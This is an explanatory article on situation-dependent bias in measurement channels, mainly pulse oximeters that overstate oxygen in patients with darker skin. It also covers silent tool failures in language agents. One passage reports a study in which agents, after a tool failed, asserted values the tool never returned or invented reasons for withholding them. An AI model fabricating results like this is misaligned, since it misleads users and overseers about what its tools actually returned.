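# When an AI system's sensors, tools and data feeds are systematically wrong in some situations

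## What does it mean for a channel to be systematically wrong in some situations?

An AI system that acts in the world relies on sensors, software tools, databases and data feeds to learn the state of the world. Some of these sources are accurate on average but err in the same direction for certain people, in certain weather or on certain inputs. One well-documented example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip.

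Suppose an oximeter displays 94% for two patients, one White and one Black. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) uses pooled error figures for the two groups to calculate the chance that a patient's true arterial oxygen saturation is below 88%, where small drops in oxygen pressure cause large drops in saturation. The chance is 7% for the White patient and 14% for the Black patient. These risks come from a model, not a count of patients, and self-reported race stands in for skin pigment. A program that receives only the number 94 will treat the two patients alike, even though the Black patient is twice as likely to have dangerously low saturation.

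### The reading equation

A channel is any source through which a system learns about the world: a thermometer, a lidar, a search tool, a price feed. A reading is what the channel returns on one occasion, and the true value is the quantity that the reading ought to match. In oximetry the reading goes by the symbol SpO2, and the saturation that a laboratory measures in arterial blood by SaO2. A situation is any set of circumstances that can change how the channel errs, such as skin tone, fog or the type of query. With these terms, every reading breaks down as follows:

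reading = true value + b(situation) + noise

The term b is the bias, the average difference between the reading and the true value in that situation. Noise is the remaining scatter, which averages to zero. Averaging n independent readings divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of n but leaves b unchanged. A channel has a situation-dependent bias when b is present, or larger, only in some situations.

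Measurement scientists make much the same distinction. JCGM (2012), the joint international committee that publishes the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. It defines "bias" as an estimate of systematic error. Its nearest term to "situation" is "influence quantity", which is something that doesn't affect the quantity being measured but changes how the instrument's indication relates to the result. An example is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod.

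In practice nobody has access to the true value, so people can compute only the gap between a reading and a reference measurement. A reference measurement is a more trustworthy and usually more expensive measurement of the same quantity, like the arterial blood sample. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote from April to July 2026, reflects this by defining the error terms using reference values and treating true values as a special case. This matters for an AI system because it acts on many readings for which nobody ever takes a reference measurement.

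### Right on average, wrong for a tenth

A small example with invented numbers shows how a channel can pass an accuracy test while failing a minority. Let b be -0.2 percentage points in 90% of cases and +1.8 in the other 10%, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 3 points everywhere. The average bias is then

0.9 × (-0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.

The two biases barely change the usual overall score, the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, but noise contributes 3² = 9 to the average square and the two biases together contribute only 0.36. The score is therefore √9.36, or 3.06, compared with 3.00 for a channel with the same noise and no bias.

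| Cases | Bias | Root-mean-square error, one reading | Same, average of 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation (90%) | -0.2 | 3.01 | 0.36 |
| Affected situation (10%) | +1.8 | 3.50 | 1.82 |
| All cases | 0 | 3.06 | 0.67 |
| A channel with no bias | 0 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

With 1,250 pairs of readings and reference measurements, the sampling error of the overall score is about 0.06, as large as the difference an evaluator would be looking for. But if the evaluator knows which situation to check, 25 pairs from the affected tenth are enough to estimate the average error there to within about 0.6, which would clearly reveal a bias of 1.8.

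The last column of the table shows why collecting more readings of the same case is a poor remedy. Averaging reduces the error in all cases, but it does so far more in the ordinary ones, so the ratio of the affected cases' error to the ordinary cases' error rises from 1.2 to 5. Smoothing can also leave systematic error in place. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) note that when activity trackers undercount some kinds of movement, a smoother curve can look more coherent but still contain the systematic error. In simulation studies that they cite, correcting explicitly for measurement error reduced the error of the estimated association between activity and body fat by roughly 80% to 90%.

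The same arithmetic applies to real oximeters. Researchers commonly combine the mean error and the standard deviation into one root-mean-square error, as above. Benner and colleagues used pooled mean errors of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80, which give root-mean-square errors of 4.63 and 3.83. Removing the mean error for Black patients would lower their root-mean-square error only from 4.63 to 4.48. Unlike in the invented example, the noise can also depend on the situation. The wider scatter among Black patients accounts for part of the doubled risk at a reading of 94%.

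An average bias of zero depends on the mix of cases as well as on the channel. If the invented device is moved to a clinic where half of the patients are in the affected group, its average bias becomes +0.8, even though the device hasn't changed. An engineer who corrects the readings by subtracting the average bias would change nothing in the old clinic and would subtract the wrong amount from every reading in the new one. In the old clinic, an observer who never records the situation sees only errors that average zero with a slightly wide scatter, and will reasonably attribute them all to noise.

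### Silent and announced errors

A silent error is a wrong reading that arrives in the normal form with no error signal. The oximeter's errors are silent because an overstated 94% looks the same as a correct one. Other failures are easy to notice, such as when a request times out, a display goes blank, or a tool returns an error message.

Software tools also have silent errors. These matter for language agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling such tools. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The catalogue's documentation gives the name of one filter slightly wrong, so the service ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply contains a plausible number and the web's standard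 code for success, so the fault can be detected only by sending further queries to the same service.

The reading equation covers this case. If 240 samples meet the first condition and 60 meet both, the reading is 240, the true value is 60 and the bias is +180. The noise is zero because the service returns the same wrong count every time the agent asks. The situation is "a query that uses the misnamed filter", and the catalogue may be flawless on other queries. Readings that are not numbers, such as a paragraph of text or a list of records, cannot be subtracted, so the equation is only an analogy for them, but one can still ask whether the channel goes wrong in the same way whenever the same circumstances return.

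Definitions of silence vary a little. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a failure loud when an error message reaches the agent and quiet when the tool returns a well-formed value with the wrong content. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for scientific research, uses a wider definition. There a failure is silent if the call appears to succeed, if the information that comes back is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and if nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the user or agent. That takes in a list that stops short although every entry on it is correct. Such lists exist: when Dip and colleagues requested more records per page than a service allows, 6 of the 14 public services they could test returned fewer records and no error. (Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have an older use of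 "silent failure", for a system that stops producing output altogether. That is nearly the opposite.)

The distinction between silent and explicit failures matters in practice because an explicit error gives the agent no false value to carry forward. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested agents on planning long tasks across a large collection of tools. After a silent failure, agents reused the wrong value in a later step in 42.2% of cases. They never used an explicit error message this way, though they sometimes kept searching down the failed branch.

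### Neighbouring problems

Silence and bias are separate properties of a fault. In Kraishan's experiments, the silent fault occurs once, shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list, and later calls behave normally. A second call would expose this random failure, but it would not expose the error in the catalogue with the misnamed filter, because that error recurs on every call.

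Situation-dependent bias is also more predictable than a deliberate attack. Skin pigment, for example, shifts an oximeter's light the same way from one day to the next. A defender can measure such a bias once against a reference, then correct for it as long as the channel and the situation stay the same. That plan is unsafe against an attacker, who can choose the error, time it to do the most harm, and change it once the defender adapts.

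Situation-dependent bias overlaps with the problem of unfamiliar inputs, where a system meets data unlike its training data, and the two are easy to confuse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists sensor and software faults among the causes of unfamiliar inputs, including blurred camera images and a temperature module that reports Celsius to a system that works in Fahrenheit. On a 20 °C day, that system receives 20 when the correct figure is 68, an error of -48 degrees. Because 20 °F is an ordinary winter temperature, a detector that looks for unusual values may not flag it. The error depends on the true temperature, which is therefore part of the situation, and it disappears at -40, where the two scales meet. An input can also be entirely new to a system and still be read correctly.

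Finally, the error may arise in the agent rather than the channel, as when an agent misreads a correct table or draws a bad inference from it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents that, after a tool fails, assert a value the tool never returned or invent a reason for withholding one. This happened in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. A log of the tool calls is usually enough to distinguish this from a channel error, because one can compare the agent's answer with what the tool returned. If the two agree and the answer is still false, the channel is the next thing to check.

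### Two senses of "calibration"

In measurement science, calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with standards of known value, then using that comparison to establish a rule for converting later readings into results. In everyday speech, the word also covers altering the instrument so that it shows the right value. JCGM calls that "adjustment" and warns against confusing the two, since adjusting an instrument sensibly requires calibrating it first.

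Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use "calibration" to mean how well stated confidence matches actual frequency. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% probability occur. The word has the instrument sense when it is applied to an oximeter, a camera or a lidar, and the forecaster's sense when it is applied to a probability or a model's confidence in an answer.

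Both kinds of calibration can hold overall and fail in a particular situation. The invented device above needs no correction on average but still overstates by 1.8 points in a tenth of its cases. For calibration in the forecaster's sense, suppose a monitoring program assigns a 10.5% risk of dangerously low oxygen to every reading of 94%, in a hospital where the two kinds of patient described earlier are equally common. Their true risks of 7% and 14% average 10.5%, so the program is perfectly calibrated at that reading, even though its estimate is too high for every patient of one kind and too low for every patient of the other.

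### From the reading to the decision

How much a systematic error matters depends on how the reading is used. Tekwe and colleagues examined data from 45 people who wore two brands of continuous glucose sensor at the same time. Clinicians regard glucose below 70 mg/dL for more than 4% of the monitored time as a sign of trouble. Seventeen of the 45 people exceeded that limit according to one sensor, but none did according to the other. Average glucose may differ only modestly between two such devices, and the disagreement does not by itself show which of them was right.

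A case like this raises two questions. How does an error of a few points in a reading lead to a missed danger or a needless treatment? And what could an agent that depends on the channel observe to learn that the readings were wrong?

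## Why do pulse oximeters overstate oxygen in people with darker skin?

A pulse oximeter measures light passing through the finger and converts it into an oxygen percentage, using a formula that its manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers. The best-supported explanation for the error in darker skin is that melanin, the skin's main pigment, slightly changes the colour of the red light. The formula does not account for this change, so the same blood produces a higher reading.

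### From light to a percentage

The clip contains two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red and one infrared, and a detector on the far side of the finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs much more red light when it has no oxygen attached. The difference is smaller for infrared light, so comparing how much of each reaches the detector indicates how much of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen.

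Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too. The device separates them from arterial blood by using the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, and the transmitted light dips. For each colour, the device divides the size of the dip (ΔT) by the average amount of light transmitted (T), and then takes the ratio of the two results:

R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

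It converts R into a reading with two constants:

SpO2 = C1 - C2 × R

Manufacturers find the values of C1 and C2 by experiment rather than from theory, comparing R with the SaO2 of blood drawn from volunteers at the same moment. The volunteers breathe air with progressively less oxygen so that the data cover low as well as normal saturations. About 85% of the people in a typical calibration group have light skin, according to Benner and colleagues.

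Dividing each dip by the average fully removes the effect of skin colour only when the light has a single wavelength. In that case, a layer of pigment that blocks half of the red light halves both the dip and the average, so the quotient stays the same.

### What melanin does to the red light

An LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the light that gets through is shifted towards the longer ones, where haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it differ less in how much light they absorb. This makes the red dip smaller, so R falls, and the reading rises because the formula subtracts C2 × R. Benner and colleagues give this explanation.

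An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths, and each pulse removes 2.0% of the shorter and 1.6% of the longer. Without melanin the overall dip is 1.8%. If melanin lets through 40% of the shorter wavelength and 60% of the longer, the dip becomes

(0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 1.76%.

If the infrared dip is 1.8% in both cases, R falls from 1 to 0.978. With C1 = 110 and C2 = 25, the reading rises from 85% to about 85.6%, although the blood is the same.

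The manufacturer could lower C1 until the darker-skinned person's reading came out at 85%, but the lighter-skinned person's reading would then be 84.4%. Benner and colleagues therefore argue that recruiting a different calibration group cannot remove the bias. Calibrating on mostly dark-skinned volunteers would give accurate readings for people like them and false alarms for people with light skin. The two constants can fit only one amount of melanin, and the device doesn't measure how much melanin the light passes through.

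The same account explains why readings also scatter more in darker skin. Melanin is unevenly clumped in the skin, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much of it the light passes through. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) add in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* that in dark-skinned people the finger is often much darker just behind the cuticle than beyond it. The error can therefore depend on finger size and how far the finger goes into the clip.

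Pologe and colleagues tested the optical explanation without using skin. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers at eight levels of oxygen and placed a glass slide in the light's path, either clear or coated with a nail polish that absorbs light in a similar pattern to melanin. The polish shifted the red LED's central wavelength by about 7 nanometres. An ordinary oximeter then read too high, and the error grew as the oxygen level fell. This pattern is expected because, near this wavelength, haemoglobin's absorption changes steeply with wavelength when it carries no oxygen and hardly at all when it does, so the same shift has a larger effect when the blood carries less oxygen.

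An experiment on live pigs supports the same conclusion. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigmented skin made red-light absorption change less when oxygen changed, and that the oximeter's output changed less as a result.

### A trial with lasers

If the width of the LED's band causes the bias, a light source with a very narrow band should remove it. Pologe and colleagues built prototype oximeters with a red laser whose band is less than 1 nanometre wide. The nail polish did not affect the prototypes' readings. The team then compared four of the prototypes with two commercial LED devices on 18 healthy volunteers. Nine had skin in the three darkest levels of the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale, and nine had skin in the three lightest.

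| Device | Bias, light skin | Bias, dark skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 2.27 | 3.07 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototypes | -0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over the whole range of saturations. They fit the theory, but they also show that pigment isn't the only source of error, since the Rad-97 overstated oxygen by more than 2 points even in light skin. Eighteen people is a small sample, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototypes.

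Benner and colleagues, who did not take part in the trial, also recommend single-wavelength light, and they calculate that it would make dangerous overstatements much rarer in both White and Black patients. But they note that lasers need checks to ensure they don't overheat the skin, and that filters that narrow an LED's band are expensive and work differently at different angles. They add that manufacturers may need a regulatory reason to change a product that already sells.

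### Poor blood flow

The pulse is a small part of the light signal, and it shrinks further when little blood reaches the finger. Low blood pressure can cause this, as can drugs that raise blood pressure. Draft guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), warns that a weak pulse signal can lead to inaccurate readings. It also reports a 2022 expert panel's view that factors other than pigment, including poor blood flow, explain part of the difference between patients with dark and light skin.

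Low blood flow and dark skin seem to worsen each other's effects. Pologe and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 146 healthy volunteers in which readings were too high more often in people with darker skin, and low blood flow appeared to add to the error. The "situation" in the reading equation is then a combination of skin tone and circulation. Tests on healthy volunteers can easily miss that combination, which is common in intensive care. The laser trial doesn't show whether lasers would help such patients, because the researchers analysed only readings taken when the pulse signal was reasonably strong.

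### How the problem came to light

Researchers have documented the effect of pigment on oximeters since at least 1987. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2023) traces the first report of overstated readings in healthy dark-skinned volunteers to a 2005 study by Bickler and colleagues. The same laboratory later found that the overstatement was largest when true saturation was below 80%.

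The subject reached a wide audience in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on hidden hypoxaemia, which is dangerously low blood oxygen while the oximeter's reading looks acceptable. They defined it as SaO2 below 88% with a reading between 92% and 96%. (Studies set different cut-offs, so their rates aren't directly comparable.) Among University of Michigan patients receiving extra oxygen, it occurred in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, also cites these figures. In a second group, from several hospitals, the rates were 17% and 6%, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

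Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, examined many more patients. From five American databases, they took the first arterial blood test of each hospital stay and matched it with an oximeter reading from the previous five minutes, which gave 87,971 pairs. They defined hidden hypoxaemia more loosely, as an SaO2 below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more. It affected about 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. Among patients whose readings were between 93% and 96%, the rates were 10.9% and 6.5%. The gap is in the same direction as in Sjoding's letter, but narrower.

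### What happens to the patients

Wong and colleagues also found that 20.6% of Black patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of those without it. Among White patients the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%. Patients with and without hidden hypoxaemia had similar organ failure scores at the time of the blood test, but a day later the scores averaged 7.2 and 6.3 respectively, where a higher score is worse. Hidden hypoxaemia was still associated with death and organ failure after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the initial score, although that score was missing for more than half of the hospital stays.

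This does not establish that the misleading readings caused the deaths. Patients may have deteriorated because nobody treated their low oxygen. But severe illness disturbs blood flow, which can make an oximeter read wrongly. Hidden hypoxaemia may therefore partly be a sign of how ill someone already is. Wong and colleagues consider both explanations plausible.

Doctors ordered an arterial blood test, the reference measurement, in 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters and 2.8% of Black patients', although the two groups had similar scores for heart and lung failure. Only this test can reveal hidden hypoxaemia, so the study may have missed more cases among Black patients.

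In a later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr and colleagues (2024) concluded that hidden hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. They found too little evidence to say firmly whether it harms one racial group more than another. Few studies had examined that question, and most of those had estimated how common hidden hypoxaemia was separately from how it related to outcomes.

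One accurate reading does not guarantee that the next will be accurate. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena et al., 2022) examined general wards in American veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive care. When a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring if the patient was White, but less so if the patient was Black. A doctor, or a prediction model that takes SpO2 as an input, therefore cannot reliably correct a Black patient's readings from a single earlier comparison.

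Doctors also rely on oximeter readings outside intensive care. A reading below 88% is one of the criteria for giving home oxygen to people with chronic lung disease, so an overstatement of a few points can leave someone who needs oxygen without it. Sleep clinics use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that compared scoring based on oxygen readings with scoring based on airflow. The oxygen-based method picked up roughly 20% fewer of the airflow events in Black participants than in White ones. The weakened response seen in the pig experiment would produce this result, because the oximeter would show a smaller fall in oxygen than the one that occurred.

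### The EXAKT study

Most of this evidence uses race in place of skin tone and comes from records that mix many models of oximeter. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports on EXAKT, a British study that avoided both problems. EXAKT tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home.

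The researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, deliberately including many with darker skin. Staff put two of the five oximeter models on the fingers of one hand, noted both readings and immediately drew arterial blood. The 5,656 blood samples provided reference measurements for 11,018 oximeter readings. The researchers also measured the skin tone of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected colour. They converted the result to an angle that is above 55° for very light skin and below -30° for dark skin.

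At any given true saturation, the five models read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher, depending on the model, for a patient with typical dark skin (-44°) than for one with typical light skin (46°).

This small shift had a large effect on how often the devices missed low oxygen. The home-monitoring scheme told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, so Martin and colleagues calculated how often a device displayed more than 94% when true saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, these false negatives occurred in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for people with darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for people with lighter skin. For all five models, the rate was at least 2.3 times as high for people with darker skin.

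Miss rates also varied widely between oximeter models. The best model missed 7.6% of cases in people with dark skin, compared with 26.9% for the worst model in people with light skin. Models that tended to read low missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

False alarms were less common in people with darker skin, as one would expect if pigment raises every reading. If it raised them all by the same amount and had no other effect, a higher alarm threshold for people with darker skin would fully restore the balance between false alarms and missed cases of low oxygen. But the devices also tended to be slightly worse at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in darker skin, whatever the threshold. Greater scatter in the readings could explain this, but a uniform shift could not.

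EXAKT also has limits. It tested oximeters meant for home use on critically ill patients, and poor blood flow in their fingers may have exaggerated the effect of skin tone. Only about 3% of the blood samples had a saturation below 88%, so the estimates for the most dangerous cases are imprecise. The results may not hold for the more expensive oximeters in hospitals, although Martin and colleagues cite a pilot study of one such device in 12 critically ill patients, which found considerable overstatement in darker skin.

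### Why the standard score did not show it

Manufacturers summarise an oximeter's accuracy with a single root-mean-square error, known as A_RMS. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in this score across skin tones. One reason is that most of the score comes from noise, as in the invented example of the previous section. The other is that all five models read too low when saturation was high and too high when it was low, so adding a point to every reading reduces the error in well-oxygenated patients and increases it in those who are short of oxygen.

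The two effects can cancel, or worse. Suppose a device reads 1 point too low when saturation is above 92% and 1 point too high otherwise, with noise of 3 points, and suppose dark skin adds 1 point throughout. In EXAKT about 16% of blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower. With that mix, the scores are

light skin: √(9 + 1) = 3.16

dark skin: √(9 + 0.84 × 0² + 0.16 × 2²) = 3.10.

The device gets a slightly better score in dark skin, even though it overstates low oxygen there by twice as much.

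The same pattern helps explain the findings of EquiOx, a study that the FDA commissioned from the University of California, San Francisco. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led it, presented the results at a cardiology conference in March 2025. According to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, the study covered 1,760 pairs of measurements from 631 critically ill adults, 14% of whom had dark skin. The conference summary, the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), reports that oximeters often read lower than the blood test. When a reading was too high, however, the patient was more likely to have dark skin, which is consistent with the earlier studies. Healio (2025) reported that the devices were especially poor at detecting low oxygen in that group. Hendrickson also said, in a report by the American College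 of Cardiology (2025), that the devices' readings were much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers in validation studies.

### Studies that found no difference

Not every study has found an effect. Martin and colleagues point to two of the largest earlier studies that, like theirs, collected new measurements from patients. One, with 394 intensive care patients, found more bias in patients with darker skin. The other, with 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients, found that skin tone made no difference. Both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone.

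Errors in classifying skin tone make a real difference look smaller. If the true gap between two equal-sized groups is 1.5 points and an observer puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, the measured gap shrinks to 0.9 points. Race is an even rougher guide, since people who identify with the same race vary widely in skin tone, and it can also bring in differences unrelated to pigment. Pigment alone is unlikely to explain the order of the groups in one study of covid-19 patients that Barker and Wilson cite, where oximeters overstated saturations of 85% to 89% by 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients.

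Poor measurement of skin tone cannot explain every negative result, however. The manufacturer Masimo is running a trial called INSPIRE, which measures skin tone with instruments in critically ill patients. Medical Economics (2025) reported that interim results showed similar accuracy across skin tones, and Sleep Review reported no hidden hypoxaemia up to that point. These are early results from a company testing its own product, but it is plausible that some devices have a smaller bias than others. Barker and Wilson object that nearly all the studies of hospital records pooled devices from several manufacturers and drew conclusions about oximeters in general. The laser trial lends this objection some support, since the gap between dark and light skin was 0.8 points for the Masimo device and 2.2 for the Medtronic one. So does a laboratory study of 11 fingertip models, cited by Martin and colleagues,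 in which nine performed worse in the darkest skin and two did not.

### What regulators ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for oximeters allows tests on as few as ten people and uses only A_RMS to assess accuracy. Martin and colleagues write that it has no rules on skin tone, while Pologe and colleagues write that at least two of the ten people must have dark skin. Either way, a device can pass despite a sizeable bias in people with darker skin.

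The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 would require much more evidence. A manufacturer would test at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements at saturations from 70% to 100%. At least a quarter of the participants would come from each of three bands of the Monk scale, and the testers would also measure skin colour with an instrument. A_RMS would have to be below 3%. The bias would have to differ between skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points at saturations up to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above that. The same limits would apply to the difference in bias across a 100° change in the skin-tone angle.

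Martin and colleagues consider the draft's 1.5-point limit too loose, because it lies at the upper end of the differences they observed. The test is somewhat stricter in practice, because the manufacturer would have to show that the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the limit, not just the estimate. If individuals' average errors vary by about 1.5 points within each group (an assumed figure), comparing two groups of 38 people gives a margin of about 0.7 points either way, so only a device with an estimated difference below 0.8 would pass. Their objection still holds, because the draft limits the difference in average readings rather than the missed cases of low oxygen that harm patients. A shift of 0.6 points could still pass, and in EXAKT even the models with the smallest shifts missed low oxygen more than twice as often in people with dark skin.

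The guidance is not binding and not yet final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list of documents to publish over the following twelve months if resources permit. The draft also encourages manufacturers to retest oximeters already on sale, and the FDA plans to publish a list of models that perform equally well across skin tones, according to MedTech Dive.

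ISO was still revising its standard when the EXAKT results appeared in January 2026. Pologe and colleagues describe a 2025 draft of the revision that raises the minimum to 24 participants, with at least six from the three darkest Monk levels and six from the three lightest. Under the same assumption about how much individuals vary, comparing six people with six gives a margin of error of almost 2 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a 1.5-point gap from no gap.

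## How does a wrong reading become a wrong decision?

An oximeter that overstates oxygen by one point does no harm until somebody relies on the reading. The error can then keep the reading above the threshold below which a doctor or a program would have intervened. It can also recur in every reading, so averaging many of them makes an agent more confident in a wrong figure. A machine-learning model trained on the readings can learn the error. And because the reading looks reassuring, nobody has a reason to order the test that would expose it.

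### Small shifts near a threshold

Many rules compare a reading with a fixed cut-off. Martin and colleagues explain that England's home-monitoring scheme, for instance, told people to go to an emergency department if their oxygen saturation reading was 92% or lower. A reading that is one point too high makes no difference to someone whose true saturation is 98%, but it means someone just under the cut-off is not told to go. This is how shifts of around a point more than doubled the rate of missed cases in EXAKT.

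Benner and colleagues give a formula for the danger behind a single reading. They assume that the gap between SpO2 and SaO2 follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a patient whose reading is s, the chance that SaO2 is below 88% is then

1 - Φ((s - 88 - μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a reading of 94%, the two groups' pooled mean errors and standard deviations give

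Black patients: 1 - Φ((94 - 88 - 1.16) / 4.48) = 1 - Φ(1.08) = 14%

White patients: 1 - Φ((94 - 88 - 0.44) / 3.80) = 1 - Φ(1.46) = 7%.

Bias and scatter contribute about equally to the gap. A patient with the Black group's mean error and the White group's scatter has a risk of about 10%, while one with the White group's mean error and the Black group's scatter has a risk of about 11%. A hospital that subtracted the extra 0.72 points of bias from Black patients' readings would therefore still leave them with a risk of 11% at a corrected reading of 94%. To lower the risk to 7%, it would have to treat a reading of 95.7% in a Black patient like a reading of 94% in a White patient, a shift of 1.7 points, which is more than twice the difference in bias.

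A wrong reading can lead to a missed danger or a needless test, depending on the threshold for acting. For example, the monitoring program assigns a risk of 10.5% to every patient with a reading of 94%. If the hospital sets the threshold for a blood test at 12%, the program orders none at this reading and misses the Black patients, whose actual risk is above 12%. If the threshold is 10%, the program orders a test for everyone at this reading, including the White patients, whose actual risk is below 10%.

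The relative gap in risk between Black and White patients is widest at the readings that look safest. According to Benner and colleagues, a Black patient's risk is about 1.5 times a White patient's at a reading of 92% and about 6.6 times at 100%. But the risks at 100% are small (0.8% for Black patients and 0.1% for White patients, by the same formula), and they depend heavily on the assumption that extreme errors follow a normal curve.

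The formula also assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on the reading, which is a simplification. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) divided readings into three ranges and found that as the reading fell, the average overstatement shrank, while the gap between Black and White patients grew from 0.93 points at readings of 97% or more. These two departures affect the formula's answer in different ways, so we compared it with actual blood tests. Averaged over the four readings from 93% to 96%, the formula gives risks of about 12% for Black patients and 6% for White patients. Wong and colleagues found 10.9% and 6.5% in that range. The formula is close, though it seems to exaggerate the difference in risk a little.

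### Confidence from repeated readings

An agent that distrusts a single reading may average many. Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 4 points, a bias adds 1.2 points to every reading, and the agent assumes there is no bias. After 100 readings, it reports an uncertainty of 4/√100, or 0.4 points. Its estimate is typically 1.2 points too high, which is three times the uncertainty it reports.

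| Readings | Uncertainty the agent reports | Typical actual error | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.18 | 94% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.21 | under 0.1% |

Extra readings make the agent's estimate more accurate, but they raise its confidence much faster. Between 100 and 1,000 readings, confidence keeps rising while accuracy barely improves. A program that acts only when its confidence is high enough will therefore act on the estimate from 1,000 readings but not on the one from 100, although the two are about equally wrong.

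A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and, after each observation, shifts probability towards those that predicted it well. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), the statistician Robert Berk proved that when none of the hypotheses is true, the probability still concentrates, under fairly mild conditions, on whichever of them come closest to predicting the data, so the agent becomes nearly certain of something false.

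In the oximeter example, suppose the true saturation is 90%, so the readings centre on 91.2%. The agent considers only hypotheses in which the readings centre on the true value, which excludes the correct one, in which they centre 1.2 percentage points above it. The agent therefore concludes that the saturation is 91.2%. This hypothesis fits the readings perfectly, so the agent won't detect the error by checking how well its model fits.

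An agent can become very confident this way. For example, it might believe that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of 10 for either heads or tails is ordinary, and the agent then favours one false hypothesis over the other by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

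An agent can avoid this by treating the bias as another unknown. If it allows for a constant bias with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, its reported uncertainty after 100 readings is √(0.4² + 1.2²), or 1.26, and further readings cannot bring it below 1.2. The allowance is hard to choose because these readings contain no information about the size of the bias.

Hospital data fit this picture only partly. Benner and colleagues cite a study by Henry and colleagues in which 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had hidden hypoxaemia when staff took only one measurement. With several measurements, the rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Repeated measurement went with far fewer missed cases, but a gap remained. If the bias were constant, the relative gap should have grown as noise averaged out, but it shrank slightly, from 1.7 times to 1.5. Patients whom staff measure often may differ from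 those they measure once. Some of pigment's effect may also behave like noise, since it varies when the clip moves.

### Learning from biased readings and true outcomes

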